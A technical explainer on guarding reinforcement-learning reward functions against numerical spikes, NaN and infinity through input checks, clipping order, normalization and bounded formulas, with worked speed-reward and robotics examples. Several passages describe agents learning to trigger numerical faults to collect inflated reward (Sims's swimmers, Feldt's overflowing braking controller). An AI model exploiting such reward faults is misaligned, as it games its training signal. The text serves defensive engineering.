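# Reward clipping, normalization and bounded ranges as defenses against numerical reward spikes

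## Where extreme rewards come from and where a defense can act

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, using numerical feedback. A reward function returns a number for what the agent did, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In practice, the reward function is ordinary code and can fail like any other code. It can divide by a number close to zero, overflow, or read a counter that has wrapped around. The result may be a reward spike, which is a reward pushed far outside the task's valid range by a numerical fault in the reward code, the measurement or the simulator.

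Engineers can defend an agent against extreme rewards by writing reward functions with a bounded range, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself (clipping), or dividing rewards by an estimate of their spread (normalization). Clipping became common for a different reason. It let a single set of training settings work on Atari games whose rewards differ more than a thousandfold, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) recounts.

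### Rewards, returns and targets

An agent picks actions by its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training aims at the return, not just the next reward:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this sum stays finite over an endless interaction if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Designers set γ explicitly, but whether the rewards are bounded depends on the reward code. If no reward exceeds R in size, the return cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), which is 100·R at γ = 0.99. If the rewards are unbounded, so is the return. A spike also changes the returns counted from earlier steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000,000 adds about 366,000 to the return counted from a hundred steps earlier.

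Many algorithms also train a value network to predict the return from a given situation. Its training target is usually the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of later rewards, so a spike enters the target at full size. If the network learns to predict that target, the inflated prediction enters the targets of earlier situations too.

Methods that directly adjust the policy use the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action or answer did than a baseline. Its sign determines whether the behavior becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

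### A speed reward and the ways it breaks

Suppose the task is to rewrite a program so that it runs faster, and the reward is

reward = reference time / measured time.

Language-model training for GPU code uses this ratio of reference time to measured time, as in *CUDA-L1* (2025) and *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026). Suppose the reference program takes 10 milliseconds and honest rewrites take between 8 and 10, so honest rewards run from 1 to 1.25. Because the measured time is in the denominator, a reading that is too short changes the reward more than one that is too long by the same factor. For a 10 ms program, a reading ten times too long lowers the reward by 0.9, while a reading ten times too short raises it by 9. A faulty reading of 10 nanoseconds gives a reward of 1,000,000.

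If the reading is exactly 0, the outcome depends on the software. Plain Python stops with an error, but the array library NumPy by default only issues a warning and continues, according to *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a guide from the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3. The reward is then infinity, or NaN ("not a number") if the reference time is also 0. Infinity and NaN are called non-finite values.

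Zero readings can occur in ordinary setups. The conference talk *time.monotonic vs time.perf_counter* (Häußge, 2021) listed one of Python's standard clocks as ticking 64 times a second on Windows, or once every 15.6 ms. A 10 ms program that starts at a random moment has about a 36% chance of finishing before the next tick, in which case the clock measures its duration as zero. If the reward program times the reference in the same way, both readings are zero in about one run in eight. Zero readings can also come from configuration, as in the physics engine MuJoCo, where every built-in timer reports a duration of 0 until the user installs a timing function.

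Integers break differently, because a fixed-size integer that grows past its maximum wraps around and continues from the other end of its range. In an example from NumPy's documentation, multiplying the 16-bit integers 32,000 and 3 with error handling off gives 30,464 instead of 96,000. If the speed reward reads its time from an unsigned 16-bit counter of microseconds, which wraps at 65,536, a slow program that takes 65,537 microseconds registers as 1 microsecond and gets a reward of 10,000. One that takes 74 ms registers as 8.464 ms and gets 1.18 instead of 0.14.

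Simulators are another source of extreme rewards. A physics engine advances in small time steps, and errors can build up across them until positions and velocities diverge. A reward computed from a diverging velocity also diverges. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting*, the help page of a robot-training library, describes non-finite values that spread from the physics state to the policy network and crash the run, which at least makes the problem visible. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, a widely used set of simulated control tasks, write that learning agents are "very good at discovering and exploiting instabilities". They trace the observation to Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in 1994. His swimmers twitched small body parts quickly, which made the simulator's integration errors accumulate and add energy that propelled them through the water.

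### What one huge target does to a network

A value network usually ends in a linear layer. Write its prediction as f(x) = W·h(x) + b, where h(x) stands for the features that the lower layers compute. With a squared loss, the error is δ = f(x) − Y for a target Y, and one step of gradient descent with step size α changes the weights as follows:

- last layer: W ← W − α·δ·h(x)ᵀ
- lower layers: θ ← θ − α·J·Wᵀ·δ, where J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to θ

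In the last layer, the change is proportional to the error, so it grows linearly with the size of the target. The lower-layer update contains both W and δ. Once W has grown to match large targets, both factors scale with the target and the update grows quadratically. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that each doubling of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers, for no good reason. When the first spike arrives, W still has its old size, so the lower-layer update grows only linearly. Quadratic growth requires targets that are repeatedly large.

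Even in a linear layer, one extreme target can badly distort predictions. With a step size of 0.0001, ten active features of size 1, and a current prediction of 1, an ordinary target of 1.2 moves each last-layer weight by 0.00002. A target of 1,000,000 moves each by about 100. On the next similar input, the network predicts roughly 1,000 instead of 1, so even an ordinary target produces an extreme error, which backpropagation multiplies by the oversized weights as it passes to earlier layers. Because deep networks are strongly non-linear, a jump of this kind can also move the parameters into a region where the error is high everywhere.

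A small experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues shows that rare large targets can slow learning on all the other samples even when training doesn't diverge. A network received the binary digits of an integer and had to output the integer. Ordinary samples ran from 0 to 1,023, but every thousandth sample had the target 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a step size of about 0.0003, a tenth of what variants with normalized targets could use, and its error hardly fell between the large samples. RMSprop, an optimizer that already divides gradients by their recent magnitude, did about as poorly. The large target in this test was correct, so the result measures only how much it disrupted learning. A faulty target would also train the network toward a wrong value.

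Targets that stay large do harm more slowly. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later learning suffers because networks tend to encode a large average target in their weights instead of in the bias term meant for it, and because the large squared errors can make the weights grow rapidly. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) isolated the effect in regression without reinforcement learning, where networks first trained on heavily offset targets learned a second task less well than networks first trained on targets with no offset. This evidence concerns sustained large targets, so it applies much more to an agent that has found a way to repeat a spike than to a single bad reading.

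### Accidents, exploits and plausible wrong numbers

Some spikes are rare accidents that the agent does nothing to cause. *CUDA-L1* reports occasional spurious speedups even after timing each candidate for half an hour on a dedicated GPU. Such spikes can still do harm because they are so large. If one reading in 100,000 returns 1,000,000, the fault adds 10 to the average reward, eight times the best honest score, and training credits whichever program happened to be running. The sensible remedy is to discard or shrink the value before it reaches an update, which loses little because the value carried no information about the program.

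When an agent can trigger a fault at will, shrinking the reward protects the network but leaves the incentive to trigger the fault. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised this concern early, with the example of an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function and uses it to collect extremely high reward. Behavior that repeatedly triggers a numerical fault because doing so increases the reward is a numerical exploit; Sims's swimmers are a real case. If the largest reward the agent can receive is capped at 10, the exploit still yields eight times as much as the best program that doesn't use it. Designers have to fix the fault itself. Tassa and colleagues ran a variety of learning agents on all their tasks and revised the designs until the physics was stable and could not be exploited.

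An accidental reward spike can become an exploit during training. With the 64-tick clock, a 10 ms program is timed at zero in 36% of runs and an 8 ms program in 49%. The agent's behavior therefore already affects the odds of an infinite reward, and training can reinforce any behavior that raises them.

Some wrong rewards look normal. The 74 ms program with its reward of 1.18 is one example, and no limit on the size of rewards would catch it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a real case that Robert Feldt encountered in 1997. He was evolving control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and the score favored low mechanical stress. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which earned a perfect score. The extreme number existed only inside the simulator,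 and the learning algorithm received an excellent but ordinary-looking score that it could obtain repeatedly.

Filtering cannot solve this in principle. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that, without some assumption about how the observed reward differs from the true one, no agent can be sure of outperforming one that acts at random. That information has to come from outside the reward, from a source such as a second clock, an independent test of the result, or a person who finds a near-perfect score suspicious, as Feldt did.

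### The path from reward program to gradient

A reward passes through several stages between the measurement and the change in the network's weights, and each defense acts at one of them. The table shows what happens to the faulty 10 ns reading at each stage, assuming an unbounded reward formula and a clip at 10.

| Stage | Defense that can sit there | What becomes of the 10 ns reading |
|---|---|---|
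| Measurement | Finer clock, repeated timing | Enters as 10 ns |
| Reward program | Formula with a bounded range | Becomes a raw reward of 1,000,000 |
| Finite check | Rejection of infinity and NaN | Passes, because a million is finite |
| Clip | Fixed upper and lower limit | Becomes 10 |
| Normalizer | Division by a running estimate of spread | Becomes 10 divided by that estimate |
| Target or advantage | PopArt (a method that rescales targets), or normalization within a group of answers | Combines with predictions or with other rewards |
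| Loss and gradient | Huber loss | Moves the weights by a limited amount |

The raw reward is the number the reward program returns, before any later check, clip or rescaling. A bound inside the reward program acts before everything else in the software except the measurement code. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps its speed term at 1.5 inside the reward program, and *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the logarithm of the speedup and clips it there. Both do this to keep timing outliers from dominating.

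A reading of 0 produces an infinite raw reward, which the finite check stops. If the clip ran before the check, it would turn infinity into 10, which would pass the check. The result for NaN is less predictable because clipping functions handle it differently. The normalizer should come after the clip because its estimate of spread carries over from one reward to the next, so an unclipped reward of a million would distort the scaling of the legitimate rewards that follow.

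The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, acts at the last stage, where errors update the weights. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) counts it among the techniques that limit the influence of extreme errors. Beyond the loss's threshold, an error of a million has the same effect on the weight update as an error of ten. But the loss doesn't change the target, so if the spike recurs, the prediction still climbs toward a million in small steps.

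## Catching NaN and infinity before any clipping

Clipping seems to make a separate check for non-finite values unnecessary, because whatever goes in should come out between the limits. Infinity does come out that way, as the cap. What happens to NaN depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the arguments. These three lines of Python clip a reward r to the range from −1 to 1, and they agree on every ordinary number:

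| Code | Result when r is NaN |
|---|---|
| `max(-1, min(1, r))` | 1 |
| `max(-1, min(r, 1))` | −1 |
| `min(max(r, -1), 1)` | NaN |

The cause is a rule of floating-point arithmetic. Peters (2016), a Python core developer, explained on Python's bug tracker that NaN is "unordered", meaning it is not less than, equal to or greater than any value, including itself. Any <, > or == comparison with NaN is therefore false.

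Python's `min` keeps its first argument unless a later one is smaller. In `min(1, nan)`, the test "NaN < 1" fails, so 1 stays, and the outer `max` returns 1, the best reward on the scale. In `min(nan, 1)`, the test "1 < NaN" fails, so NaN stays. The outer `max` then starts from −1, and the test "NaN > −1" fails, so the result is −1. In the third line, NaN comes first in both calls, so the result is NaN.

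For a speed reward computed with NumPy, the clip `max(0, min(10, r))` therefore returns the maximum reward of 10 whenever the 64-tick clock reads zero for both programs.

### How other libraries treat NaN

| Functions | Result with one NaN argument | NaN reward clipped to −1…1 |
|---|---|---|
| Python `min`, `max` | The first argument | 1, −1 or NaN |
| NumPy `clip`, `minimum`, `maximum` | NaN | NaN |
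| NumPy `fmin`, `fmax` | The number | 1 or −1 |
| PyTorch `clamp` | NaN | NaN |
| C `fmin`, `fmax` | The number | 1 or −1 |
| IEEE 754-2019 `minimum`, `maximum` | NaN | NaN |
| IEEE 754-2019 `minimumNumber`, `maximumNumber` | The number | 1 or −1 |

*Atomic floating-point min/max* (Brito Gadeschi and Sankel, 2024) surveys these conventions for C and C++. The C standard treats NaN as missing data, so `fmin` and `fmax` return whichever argument is a number. The result no longer depends on the order of arguments within a call, but it does depend on which limit is applied first. `fmax(-1, fmin(1, r))` applies the upper limit first and turns NaN into 1, while applying the lower limit first turns it into −1. C++ leaves the result of `std::min` and `std::max` undefined for NaN, but both behave like Python's versions in every implementation surveyed.

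IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, now has separate minimum and maximum operations for returning the NaN and for returning the number. Its 2008 edition had only a number-returning pair, which the standard's committee came to regard as seriously flawed, according to the C FP group's *Min-max functions* (2020). The flaw involved signaling NaNs, which are meant to raise an exception when a program uses them. Chen (2017), in *The Removal/Demotion of MinNum and MaxNum Operations from IEEE 754™-2018*, showed that the minimum of 1, 1 and a signaling NaN could be either 1 or NaN depending on how the program grouped the comparisons, so parallel runs could disagree. Chen also found no common practice among existing implementations. Java returns NaN, and IBM's Power processors return NaN from one 32-bit instruction and the number from a 64-bit one. Chen wrote that "sometimes a NaN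 is the most interesting part of a vector; sometimes the least". In a reward, it is the most interesting part because it means the calculation failed.

NumPy defines `clip` as equivalent to `maximum` followed by `minimum`, both of which propagate NaN. The Array API standard, written for Python array libraries in general, also requires `clip` to propagate NaN. NumPy's `fmax` instead returns the element that is not NaN.

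PyTorch's `clamp` used to propagate a NaN in its input but not one in its limits. Gimelshein's *make clamp_min/max use minimum/maximum kernels, make clamp\*, correctly propagate nans* changed it to do both. On Apple's graphics chips, `clamp` still replaced NaN with a real number until *Fix torch.clamp in MPS to handle NaN correctly* later corrected this, so the same reward code could reveal a fault on one machine and hide it on another. In Triton, a language for writing GPU programs, `clamp` has an option to propagate NaN, which is off by default.

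### A test that NaN cannot pass

A hand-written range check can fail for the same reason as a hand-written clip:

```python
if abs(r) > limit:        # NaN gets through
    reject(r)

if not abs(r) <= limit:   # NaN is rejected
    reject(r)
```

The absolute value of NaN is NaN, so "NaN > limit" is false and the first version never rejects it. The second version accepts only rewards that pass a test, and NaN passes none. For ordinary numbers the two are equivalent, which makes the second one fragile: somebody tidying the code may simplify it into the first. An explicit test is safer:

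```python
if not math.isfinite(r) or abs(r) > limit:
    reject(r)
```

A test for oversized rewards has to check each element of a batch rather than only the batch's maximum. NumPy's maximum of a batch that contains a NaN is NaN, so `rewards.max() > limit` is false, and a reward of 1,000,000 in the same batch gets through along with the NaN.

Another common idiom, `r != r`, is true only for NaN. (Python's reference manual for a time wrongly listed this comparison as false, as Gamble (2019) reported in *Incorrect description of != involving NaN operands*.) The scalar test in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Nan check*, part of a reinforcement learning library, also raises an error only for NaN, so an infinite speed reward would pass either test.

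### What the standard tools catch

**`numpy.seterr`** sets how NumPy responds when an operation causes division by zero, overflow, underflow or an invalid result. For each category, the user can choose to ignore it, warn, log it or raise an error. Raising an error identifies the faulty line. But the setting takes effect only when an operation creates a bad value. As Stable-Baselines3 demonstrates, adding 1 to an existing NaN produces neither a warning nor an error, so a NaN that arrives from a simulator or a data file goes unnoticed. NumPy reports integer overflow for single integers but not for integer arrays, which wrap silently, and it cannot detect that a hardware counter wrapped before NumPy read it. Setting every category to raise an error can also stop a run unnecessarily, because a reward such as exp(−distance) may underflow harmlessly when the distance is large.

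`VecCheckNan` wraps the environment, the program that supplies the agent's observations and rewards. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_check_nan*, it checks actions, observations and rewards for NaN and infinity, and its message includes the last action or observation, which helps to locate the source. By default, it only warns, passes the bad value on to the agent, and stops checking after the first warning. Setting `raise_exception=True` makes it halt instead. It checks observations and rewards as the layer beneath it returns them, so it belongs directly around the raw environment, beneath any clipping wrapper.

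NumPy's `nan_to_num` replaces NaN and infinity without reporting them. By default, it turns NaN into 0 and positive infinity into the largest number the format can hold, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for 64-bit values. That number passes a finite check but becomes infinity again when the training code converts it to the 32-bit format that networks commonly use. Neither default is safe in general for rewards, so users have to specify other replacements.

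PyTorch's anomaly detection works later still, while the program computes gradients. It does not detect infinity, as a reply in the forum thread *Torch.clamp backward got nan values* points out.

A check before training can miss faults, so a check during training is also needed. The environment checker in the older library Stable Baselines looks for non-finite values over ten random actions. Stable-Baselines3's guide includes a deliberately broken environment that returns NaN or infinity on 2% of steps, and a ten-step check would miss even that fault about 82% of the time. A fault that occurs only after unusual actions is rarer under random play, but training may lead the agent to it.

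### What to do when a reward fails the check

The code now has to do something with the step, and the agent learns from whatever that is.

Halting the run gives the policy no incentive to produce non-finite rewards, since no update follows, but it interrupts training. If one reward in 100,000 is non-finite and each batch holds 1,024 answers, about one batch in a hundred stops the run. The Kempner Institute's *NaN detection*, a guide for a model-training library, advises against resuming from the most recent checkpoint after repeated NaN losses, because that checkpoint already contains the state that caused them. The latest checkpoint is still clean if the fault was a clock glitch that the check caught before any update. If the policy has learned to provoke the fault, it will do so again after a restart from that checkpoint.

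The effect of replacing NaN with zero depends on the range of the reward, so zero is not always as neutral as it looks. For the speed reward, zero is worse than any working program would earn. For a reward of minus the distance to a goal, zero is the best possible value, so a robot that makes the simulator return NaN gets the same reward as one standing exactly on the target. Rewards of this form are also common in language-model training. The quick-start example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a library for such training, rewards a text by minus the absolute difference between its length and 20 characters. That integer formula cannot produce NaN, but if a designer replaced it with a ratio that can, `nan_to_num` would by default give the failed calculation a perfect score.

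Returning a reward of 0 for invalid values also delays the diagnosis. In the forum thread *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, a user of the Ray library described a robot-control run in which invalid joint positions led every environment to return a reward of 0. The run continued for 30 million steps before the user inspected the network and found that most of its weights were NaN. The problem was NaN gradients, not an exploit by the agent. When the user changed the environment to stop at the first NaN, the error appeared in the network's actions, which showed that the simulator was not the source.

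Discarding the episode has the same effect on a policy update as giving it a reward equal to the baseline b, so it doesn't avoid inventing a reward. An episode with reward R contributes in proportion to its advantage, R − b, which is 0 when R equals b. Suppose half the agent's programs work and receive 1, the other half fail and receive 0, and b is the average, 0.5. A failure has an advantage of −0.5 and a discarded fault effectively has an advantage of 0, so training shifts probability from failing to triggering the fault. The average reward of the remaining episodes then rises although no program has improved. If every failure eventually becomes a fault, that average reaches 1, successes also have an advantage of 0, and training gives the agent no push to turn faults into working programs.

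Dropping a single reward from a longer episode is no better than setting it to zero, because the sum is the same either way. TRL's *GRPO trainer* allows this for separate reward functions. A function that does not apply to an answer can return None, and the trainer adds up the others. If the missing function was a penalty, omitting it counts as zero, the highest score a penalty can give.

Discarding a measurement is harmless when the agent cannot influence the condition for discarding it. For example, TRL's built-in accuracy reward returns None only if it cannot parse the reference solution, which does not depend on the model's answer. In the speed task, a zero reading is a sound reason to discard the measurement if it comes from the reference program, but not if it comes from the agent's own.

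Substituting the worst legal reward removes the attraction of the fault, provided that "worst" covers the whole remaining episode. Take a robot whose reward lies between −10 and 0 and which is 5 units from its goal with 100 steps left. Staying where it is costs 500 in total. If a fault ends the episode with a single −10, causing the fault saves 490. To remove that gain, the code has to charge the worst reward for every remaining step. With a worst reward r_min, k steps left and discount factor γ, the charge is

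r_min · (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ),

or k · r_min without discounting, which is −1,000 here.

Even a correct penalty trains the wrong behavior if honest programs often trigger the fault. The 64-tick-per-second clock reads zero more often for faster programs. Its nonzero readings for these programs are one full tick, 15.6 ms, which earns 0.64 against a fixed reference time of 10 ms. If zero readings earn 0, a 10 ms program averages 0.41 and an 8 ms program averages 0.33. The best strategy is then to slow the program down to 15.6 ms, which always earns 0.64. Penalties suit rare faults, but when a fault is this frequent, it is better to use a more precise clock or time many repetitions together.

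### A recommended order of checks

1. **Test the inputs before computing the reward.** Both times must be finite and greater than zero. If the reference reads 0 and the candidate reads one tick, the reward is an ordinary-looking 0, which no later check can recognize as a fault. With 10 ms programs and the 64-tick clock, this happens in about 23% of runs.

2. **Raise errors while computing.** Setting division by zero, overflow and invalid operations to raise an error identifies the line at fault. The reward program should catch the error for each answer separately, so that one bad measurement does not stop a thousand others.

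3. **Test each component of the reward with `isfinite`, then test the sum.** Positive and negative infinity add up to NaN, after which nobody can tell which component failed. The sum needs its own test because two huge finite numbers can overflow when the program adds them.

4. **Respond according to who could have caused the fault.** Repeat or discard a measurement that failed for reasons outside the agent's control. Otherwise charge the worst legal return, and halt if such failures become frequent. Log the original value before replacing it.

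5. **Clip and normalize only after that.** Once r is finite, all three Python clips give the same answer. A running normalizer needs this protection most, because a single infinity can leave its mean and variance non-finite for the rest of training.

6. **Test again after normalization and after any change of number format, and halt on failure.** The later code can create non-finite values of its own. A bug report reposted by Lightrun describes a trainer that normalized advantages over a batch of one, where the standard deviation is undefined, and produced NaN without a warning. Number formats matter too: a reward of 1,000,000 is finite in 32 bits but overflows to infinity in the 16-bit half-precision format, whose largest value is 65,504.

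## Writing a reward function that cannot leave its range

A reward of 1,000,000 is finite, so it passes any check for NaN or infinity. The surest way to keep such a reward from the agent is to write the formula so that no input can produce it. A programmer can prove this on paper before training starts, and the proof also covers untested inputs.

### Working out the range on paper

Interval arithmetic replaces each input by the lowest and highest values it can take and carries both through the formula. For inputs in [a, b] and [p, q]:

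- the sum lies in [a + p, b + q]
- the difference lies in [a − q, b − p]
- the product lies between the smallest and the largest of ap, aq, bp and bq
- the reciprocal of [a, b] lies in [1/b, 1/a] if the interval excludes 0, and otherwise has no limit

A reward for being close to a goal at distance d is often written as 1/(d + 1e-8), where the tiny constant prevents a division by zero. The reward can still spike to 100,000,000, because the denominator can be as small as 1e-8. In 16-bit half precision, 1e-8 rounds to 0, so the constant doesn't prevent the division by zero either. With 1/(1 + d), the denominator never falls below 1 and the reward stays in [0, 1], even at infinite distance. This holds only for non-negative d, since at d = −0.999 the formula returns 1,000. A distance cannot be negative, but a measured duration can be if the system clock moves backward between two readings.

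*Developing Custom Reward Functions*, part of the manual for LeggedGym-Ex, a library for training legged robots, includes an example with the same weakness. The example calculates an energy-efficiency reward as forward velocity / (power + 0.01) and raises negative results to zero, but sets no upper limit. A robot walking at 1 m/s on 100 watts earns about 0.01. A robot that topples forward at 1 m/s with its motors off uses no power and earns 100 throughout the fall.

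Interval arithmetic can overestimate a formula's range when a variable appears twice. For d between 0 and 10, it gives d/(1 + d) an upper limit of 10, although the true maximum is 10/11. Rewriting the formula as 1 − 1/(1 + d) gives the exact range. The rewritten formula also returns 1 when d is infinite, while the original divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN.

The method is quick enough to use on a real reward. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trains a four-legged robot with a sum of nine weighted terms. Two of them reward the robot for following commanded velocities and have the form exp(−error²/0.25), which stays between 0 and 1. Together they contribute at most 1.5, before every term is multiplied by the time step. Another term rewards long strides with twice the sum, over the feet, of each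 foot's time in the air minus half a second. Only the 20-second episode limits this term, so by the published formula it could reach 156 for four feet. A diverging simulator could keep the robot in the air that long, although a real robot would not stay up. Most of the penalties are squares of velocities, accelerations or torques and have no limit. A vertical velocity of 100 m/s gives a penalty of 40,000. Robot training still combines bounded tracking terms with unbounded penalties, as in *FT-WBC* (2026).

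### Five bounds for the speed reward

The table shows the speed reward under five bounds, with a reference time of 10 ms and a measured time of t ms. Legitimate rewrites take 8 to 10 ms, so 4 ms would be a breakthrough.

| Formula | Upper limit | t = 8 ms | t = 4 ms | Faulty 10 ns reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final clamp: min(10/t, 2) | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh(10/t) | 1 | 0.848 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
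| Exponential: exp(−t/10) | 1 | 0.449 | 0.670 | 1.000 |
| Ratio with a constant: 10/(10 + t) | 1 | 0.556 | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Floor on the denominator: 10/max(t, 1) | 10 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 10 |

A clamp is easy to read and leaves rewards already in range unchanged, but how it handles NaN depends on the library. The tanh function rises smoothly toward 1 but flattens as it does, so a breakthrough scores only slightly higher than a routine improvement. Dividing the input by a suitable scale first places the steep part of the curve where differences matter most for the task.

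The exponential and the ratio with a constant use the time directly, so a reading of zero gives 1. Both fail on negative times. The exponential returns about 22,000 at t = −100 ms, and the ratio divides by zero at t = −10 ms.

In every row, the faulty reading earns the top reward or one indistinguishable from it. The formulas can only cap that reward, because the task is meant to reward short times. Rewards based on an error handle faults better. If a simulator diverges and the velocity error becomes enormous, exp(−error²/0.25) falls to 0, the worst value in its range. Where designers have a choice, they should write the reward so that broken inputs earn the lowest value.

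### Readings below a physical floor

Another mistake is to use the floor on the denominator to repair an impossible measurement. A program that reads one gigabyte from memory at 500 gigabytes per second needs at least 2 ms. If the measured time is 10 ns, the timing failed and the program's real running time is unknown. Rounding the measurement up to 2 ms gives the program a reward of 5, which only a program running at the hardware's limit should receive.

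The code should reject the reading instead:

```python
if not t_min <= t <= t_max:
    reject(t)
r = t_ref / t
```

NaN fails the comparison, so this test rejects it too. The test also bounds the reward without a clamp. With a 2 ms minimum, a 100 ms timeout and a valid reference time of 10 ms, every accepted reward lies between 0.1 and 5.

The minimum runtime has to come from a physical argument, because a guess based on the best program so far might reject the first real breakthrough. Even a correct minimum catches only impossible readings. It would still accept the 8.464 ms that a wrapped counter showed for a program that took 74 ms.

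### The DeepMind Control Suite

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark of simulated control tasks in which every reward lies between 0 and 1 and every evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000. Tassa and colleagues chose this design to make learning curves comparable across tasks, but it also exposes faults. A return of 1,003 can only come from a bug. With a discount factor of 0.99, no true value exceeds 100, so a value network that predicts 5,000 is wrong. They left the suite's one task with unbounded rewards, a chain of masses with a quadratic cost, out of the benchmark.

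Most of the suite's rewards come from the function `tolerance`. It returns 1 while a quantity is inside a chosen interval and, if the designer sets a margin, decreases smoothly outside the interval. Designers can average or multiply several such terms and the result will stay between 0 and 1, but adding them can produce a reward above 1.

A reward function that sets both a lower and an upper limit on a measured quantity can reject impossibly large values that a lower limit alone would reward. In a later tutorial by Tassa and colleagues, a simulated creature must press a button with a force between 5 and 10 units. The program checks the force after each of 25 physics steps, and the reward is the number of successful checks divided by 25. A contact glitch that produces a force of 1,000,000 adds nothing to the reward, and neither does NaN, which fails both comparisons. In the suite's running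 task, Cheetah, the reward is proportional to forward speed and reaches its maximum of 1 at 10 m/s. If a simulator error throws the cheetah forward at 1,000 m/s, the reward for that step is also 1.

Cheetah also shows the drawback of saturation, which is that all values beyond the bound earn the same reward. A cheetah running at 14 m/s earns no more than one running at 10, so training does not favor the higher speed. With the clamp at 2 in the speed task, programs that take 5 ms and 4 ms both earn 2. Smooth functions still produce ties, but only at more extreme inputs. For example, tanh(10) is exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

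Learning can stall before it begins if poor behaviors all earn nearly the same reward. Suppose a robot that uses the exponential tracking term is commanded to walk at 2 m/s. Standing still earns 0.0000001 and walking at 0.5 m/s earns 0.0001, so the first real progress adds only about 0.0001 to a reward with a maximum of 1.

With a higher cap, more of the good programs get different rewards, but any fault that reaches the cap also gets a larger reward. If the best honest reward is 1.25, lowering the cap from 10 to 2 cuts an exploit's maximum reward from 8 times that to 1.6 times. Some trainers for GPU code avoid this tradeoff by rewarding programs for reaching speed milestones.

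### Bounding each term or only the total

Most rewards are sums, and clamping only the total takes the least work, but it lets one faulty term determine the whole reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for correct output plus the program's speedup, capped at 2. A program that does nothing, fails the correctness test and triggers the 10 ns reading has a raw reward of 1,000,000. After the clamp it receives 2, the best possible score. If the speed term has its own cap of 1, the same program receives 1. If the designer multiplies the two terms instead of adding them, it receives 0 because its correctness term is 0.

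Penalties cause the reverse problem. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained agents in simulation to swing a double pendulum upright and hold it there, and to move a robot arm to a target pose and keep it still. The reward combined a bounded score for position with a penalty equal to the squared speed of the joints. The agents failed at both tasks. In the runs examined most closely, the pendulum stayed in its target state for at most 0.018 seconds and the arm for 0.008. When the researchers capped the speed penalty at 4 and left the position score unchanged, these times rose to 5.72 and 9.46 seconds. The value network's mean squared error on the pendulum task fell from about 26 million to about 1,000. Repeating the comparison with five random seeds gave the same pattern.

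The high speeds in this experiment were real, but squaring them disrupted the value network much as faulty spikes would. Zhang and colleagues also found that the penalty was unnecessary. Without it, the best times were 6.87 and 14.58 seconds, so the cap mostly fixed a problem that a simpler reward would have avoided.

Their pendulum reward shows why it matters where the cap is applied. The position score runs from −11 when both links hang down to 1 when both stand upright, so with a speed penalty of at most 4, the total lies between −15 and 1. Clamping the total at −15 instead would give the same range but lose information. If the squared speed is 100, the raw reward is −99 for an upright pendulum and −111 for a hanging one, and both would be clamped to −15. With only the penalty capped, the rewards are −3 and −15, so the agent still gets more for the better position.

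### A floor at zero in legged-robot training

LeggedGym-Ex builds on the training code that Rudin and colleagues released. Its `only_positive_rewards` option, on by default, sets the sum of all reward terms to zero at any step where it is negative.

The option keeps each step's reward from going negative, which removes an incentive for the robot to end episodes early. An episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground, and training code then assigns a value of zero to all future rewards. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that this zero is neutral only if rewards average zero. An untrained robot moves badly and collects mostly penalties, so without the option it gains by falling early.

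The side effect is a tie among all bad steps. A slightly clumsy step and a step in which the simulator explodes both earn 0, so the penalties stop working exactly when they are largest. The floor also favors concentrating bad behavior. Take two gaits that each earn 1 per step for tracking:

| Gait | Penalties in two steps | Sum without the floor | Sum with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
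| Jerky | 5 and 0 | −3 | 1 |

The smooth gait scores clearly better without the floor, but adding the floor makes the jerky gait earn more than twice as much as the smooth one. The logs may not make this obvious. LeggedGym-Ex records each term before it applies the floor, so the log shows a penalty of 5 that never reached the agent in full. This helps in finding the fault if the reader knows that the logged terms no longer add up to the reward.

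Multiplying nonnegative terms keeps the reward from going negative, so it needs no floor. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) computes the reward by multiplying a survival factor of 0 or 1 by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. The robot always gains by staying within bounds, but a wasteful step can earn less than an economical one.

### Bounding each step or the whole episode

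Limiting the reward per step limits the return only if the number of steps is also limited or later rewards are discounted. The Control Suite uses fixed-length episodes. An agent that can prolong an episode can collect the maximum reward for more steps.

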